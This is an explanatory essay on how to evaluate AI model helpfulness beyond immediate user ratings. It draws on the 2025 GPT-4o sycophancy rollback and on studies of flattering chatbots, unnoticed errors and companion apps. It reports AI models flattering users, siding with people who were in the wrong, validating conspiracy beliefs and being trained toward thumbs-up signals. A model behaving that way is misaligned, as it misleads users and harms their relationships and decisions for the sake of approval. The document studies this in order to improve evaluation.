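Even if a user profile predicted every one of Ben's choices, an evaluator using it could score a response wrongly. The evaluator could score any response exactly as Ben would, but users can give the wrong score by their own standards, as Ana did when she didn't know that some of the wallets were counterfeit. This is consistent with quality depending on the user, which only means that the correct score can differ between Ana and Ben.

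Ben is harder to correct on matters of taste, because nothing he learns later will show that a joke he laughed at didn't amuse him. But he can easily be wrong about whether a wallet is returnable, or whether advice will get him what he wants.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

"The assistant was helpful" can mean that the user says it helped, that the user would still say so later with better information, or that an outcome the user cares about improved. A thumbs-up button records only the first, although the companies' published definitions of helpfulness also mention users' deeper goals. Suppose Ben has quarrelled with his sister and wants to make up with her. The three meanings can come apart in several ways:

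| What the assistant does | Ben says at once that it helped | Ben says so later, knowing more | They make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him he did nothing wrong, when he did | Yes | No | No |
| Tells him he owes her an apology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives sound advice, but she refuses to talk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes an apology that he sends as his own | Yes | No, he feels it was fake | Yes |

The immediate verdict is the easiest to collect. For the later verdict, the evaluator has to decide what Ben needs to know before answering, such as his sister's side of the story. Outcomes depend partly on luck and other people, so one reconciliation is weak evidence about an assistant. The evaluator needs many users and should assign them to assistants at random, so that each assistant gets a similar mix of easy and hard quarrels.

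### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that reward signals score highly, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes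 made the flattery worse.

The risk was known by 2024, when Anthropic published a paper finding that people's preference for flattering answers was probably one cause of sycophancy (cited in Fortune, 2026).

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company released the new version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

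The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earned more thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well on that measure whether or not its answers had become more useful. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same things more precisely.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help with users who eventually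 see through the flattery. Users who never notice it, however, can stay satisfied for years.

### Experiments on flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how flattery affects people as well as how they rate it. The study first tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

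The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to affirm the user's actions and another to question them.

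After discussing their real conflicts, people who got the flattering version felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

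Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They were also about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. A company that chose between the two versions by asking users would therefore have picked the flattering one.

People often failed to recognize the flattery and described models that merely echoed them as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, researchers told some participants that an answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI thought less of it, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

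The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the gap in ratings may come from people disliking disapproval rather than enjoying flattery. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been blaming themselves unfairly, and for them the flattering version's reassurance would have been justified. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, but not whether any relationships recovered.

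Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

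People don't accept everything a chatbot tells them, though. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Flattery may be harder to resist because people would like to believe it.

### Errors that users don't notice

Users can also like an answer because they don't know it is wrong. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, wrote four answers to each of ten questions: correct and incorrect, each with and without a source. One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina. The incorrect answer was Penedès in Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec, and the version with a source linked to a real page about wine tours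 there. Each of 96 crowd workers rated one of the four answers to every question on four-point scales.

Łajewska and colleagues report that the errors had no significant effect on how correct workers thought the answers were, how confident they felt or how satisfied they were. However, their results table gives a p-value of 0.014 for rated correctness, which is below their significance threshold of 0.05. Even if the table is right, that p-value with 960 ratings means the errors explained only about 0.5% of the variance in rated correctness.

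The workers did care about accuracy, and tended to be more satisfied with answers they believed were correct (a correlation of 0.63). Their ratings also varied with how familiar they were with the topic, but the study found no sign that familiarity helped them tell the correct versions from the incorrect ones.

Łajewska and colleagues call the study preliminary. The effect of the errors varied between questions, so workers may have caught some of them. Ten questions are too few to show which kinds people catch. The workers also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and someone about to book a flight to Spain might have checked the answer.

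Later evidence suggests that people notice more when they see two answers together. If one answer recommends Argentina and the other Spain, the reader at least knows to check. Arena's voters tended to reject answers with bad mistakes, although an estimated 16% gave accuracy no weight. Even people with a stake in the result can miss failures. Participants who acted as customers in the τ-bench tasks rated most of the failed conversations as successes.

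Enjoyment may also make people less alert to risks. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a 2026 University of Kansas survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The survey can't show whether enjoyment lowered their concern, because people who worry less about security may find it easier to enjoy an assistant. It also didn't measure how secure the assistants were, so it can't show whether users who saw less risk were wrong.

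### Matching an assistant's personality to the user's

A user might work better with an assistant whose personality suits them, and might enjoy working with it more. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) measured both the work and the experience of teamwork. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

In the experiment, 1,258 people took a short personality test, and then each worked with a GPT-4o assistant to make advertisements for a think tank. The assistant's instructions randomly set it high or low on each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each pair had 40 minutes and could chat and edit the same advertisement. The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements in total, and about 1,200 other people rated the text, the images and how likely they were to click. After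 the task, participants answered 35 questions about how well their team had worked together.

The pairing affected the quality of the work, and the three strongest effects were all negative. Extraverted people made the worst advertisements when they worked with a conscientious assistant. Conscientious people did worse with an agreeable assistant, and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious one. Some pairings helped. For example, extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted assistant.

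The pairings had a weaker effect on how people felt about the teamwork. Together, they made a significant difference to the social side of teamwork, such as mutual support, but no single pairing did after Ju and Aral corrected for the number they tested. Even the combined effect was not significant for the practical side, such as communication and coordination. An evaluator who relied on the teamwork questionnaire would probably have missed the pairing that produced the worst work.

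The study doesn't prove that pairing affects work more than feelings. Each team's advertisements received many ratings, while each participant filled in the questionnaire at most once, so the study could detect smaller effects on work than on feelings. It also didn't measure well-being, and one 40-minute session can't show whether a pairing would grow tiresome.

Ju and Aral suggest that in the bad pairings, the assistant went along with the person's ideas too easily. The chat logs provide only weak evidence for this. When conscientious people worked with an agreeable assistant, it pushed back in 0.3% of messages, compared with 0.4% for a less agreeable one. Ju and Aral also conclude that different personalities work better together than similar ones, but this is hard to reconcile with their own results. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) lists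 the three best pairings, and in two of them the person and the assistant shared a trait. It also says Ju and Aral co-founded a company that develops personalized AI, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

### Asking again later

An evaluator can look for regret by asking users again later, but ratings also change because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire about the user, and a third had no personal information. People's ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence rose by about 0.14 points per session with all three versions, while their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed the same. They may have learned to get more out of the chatbot, or grown used to it. An evaluator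 who compared Friday's ratings of a new version with Monday's ratings of the old one might mistake this rise for an improvement in the assistant.

At the end, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided. Participants also took a test with right and wrong answers, in which they listed alternative uses for a household object. They believed their bonus depended partly on giving plausible uses, but the AI suggested some impossible ones. Users of the personalized versions accepted about as many of these as the other participants did.

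After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information felt less comfortable asking other people for advice. Asking them only about the assistant would not have revealed this change. People who had used the questionnaire-based version did not show this decline with friends or experts. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline the chatbots caused.

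Some users never regret advice that harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases where users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that the assistant had validated. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief. In about 50 other cases, users had sent messages that the assistant wrote or coached, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Asking users later whether they regretted following the assistant would reveal the harm to many in the second group but few in the first, unless the evaluator first told them the facts. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they probably missed some.

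Feeling better after a conversation is also different from being better off in the long run. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but the study did not test whether this lasted. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long experiment, compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided doing so. The relationship-building chatbots improved users' mood by 2.53 percentage points more, but this benefit shrank with repeated use, and users' psychological and social health did not improve.

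*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the service, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more. Personal assistants that mostly set timers and book flights may have no such effect.

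### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

Users who like an agreeable assistant might object that they know their own lives, and that an evaluator who marks the assistant down for the users' own good is replacing their values with the evaluator's. In the experiments on flattery, for example, treating less willingness to apologize as harm assumes that the relationship is worth repairing, and someone trying to leave a bad relationship may rightly disagree.

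Sharma and colleagues share part of this worry, although they also think satisfied users can come to harm. They argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them "however well-intentioned" it is. OpenAI also responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising users more control, including a choice of default personalities, because "a single default can't capture every preference".

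The objection is strong when the evaluator chooses the goal, but much weaker when the user does. If Ben says beforehand that he wants to make up with his sister, an evaluator who checks whether he did is using Ben's standard. The evaluator also lets him judge if they tell him that a recommended wallet can't be returned and then ask him whether the recommendation was good.

A user may also knowingly choose comfort. If Ana wants sympathy after a terrible day and knows she isn't getting an impartial opinion, her high rating is correct. The participants who called flattering models "objective", however, thought they were getting an impartial opinion when they weren't.

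Evaluators can avoid overruling anyone by reporting satisfaction, later regret and outcomes side by side. They would ask each user for a goal before the conversation and a rating straight after it, then return a month later with any relevant corrections. The results for two assistants might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction straight afterwards (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.1 |
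| Users who regretted following the advice a month later | 22% | 9% |
| Users who reached the goal they had stated | 48% | 57% |

A single total would need a weight for each row, and users would disagree about the weights. With separate rows, someone who wants company can choose A, and someone who wants to solve a problem can choose B. A company that has to pick one default for everybody still has to decide which row matters most, but it will know it is making that decision. If it had collected only the first row, it might have favored that row without noticing.

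The data in the last two rows are harder to collect. An evaluator needs about 480 users per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 48% and 57%. Detecting the difference in satisfaction would take about 250, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Many people ignore follow-up surveys. Only 37% of the Character.AI users answered the second one after about a year, and at that rate the evaluator would have to recruit about 1,300 users per assistant to get 480 replies. Recruiting more people won't correct the bias if those who regret the advice are less likely to reply, so the evaluator should report each assistant's response rate next to its regret figure.
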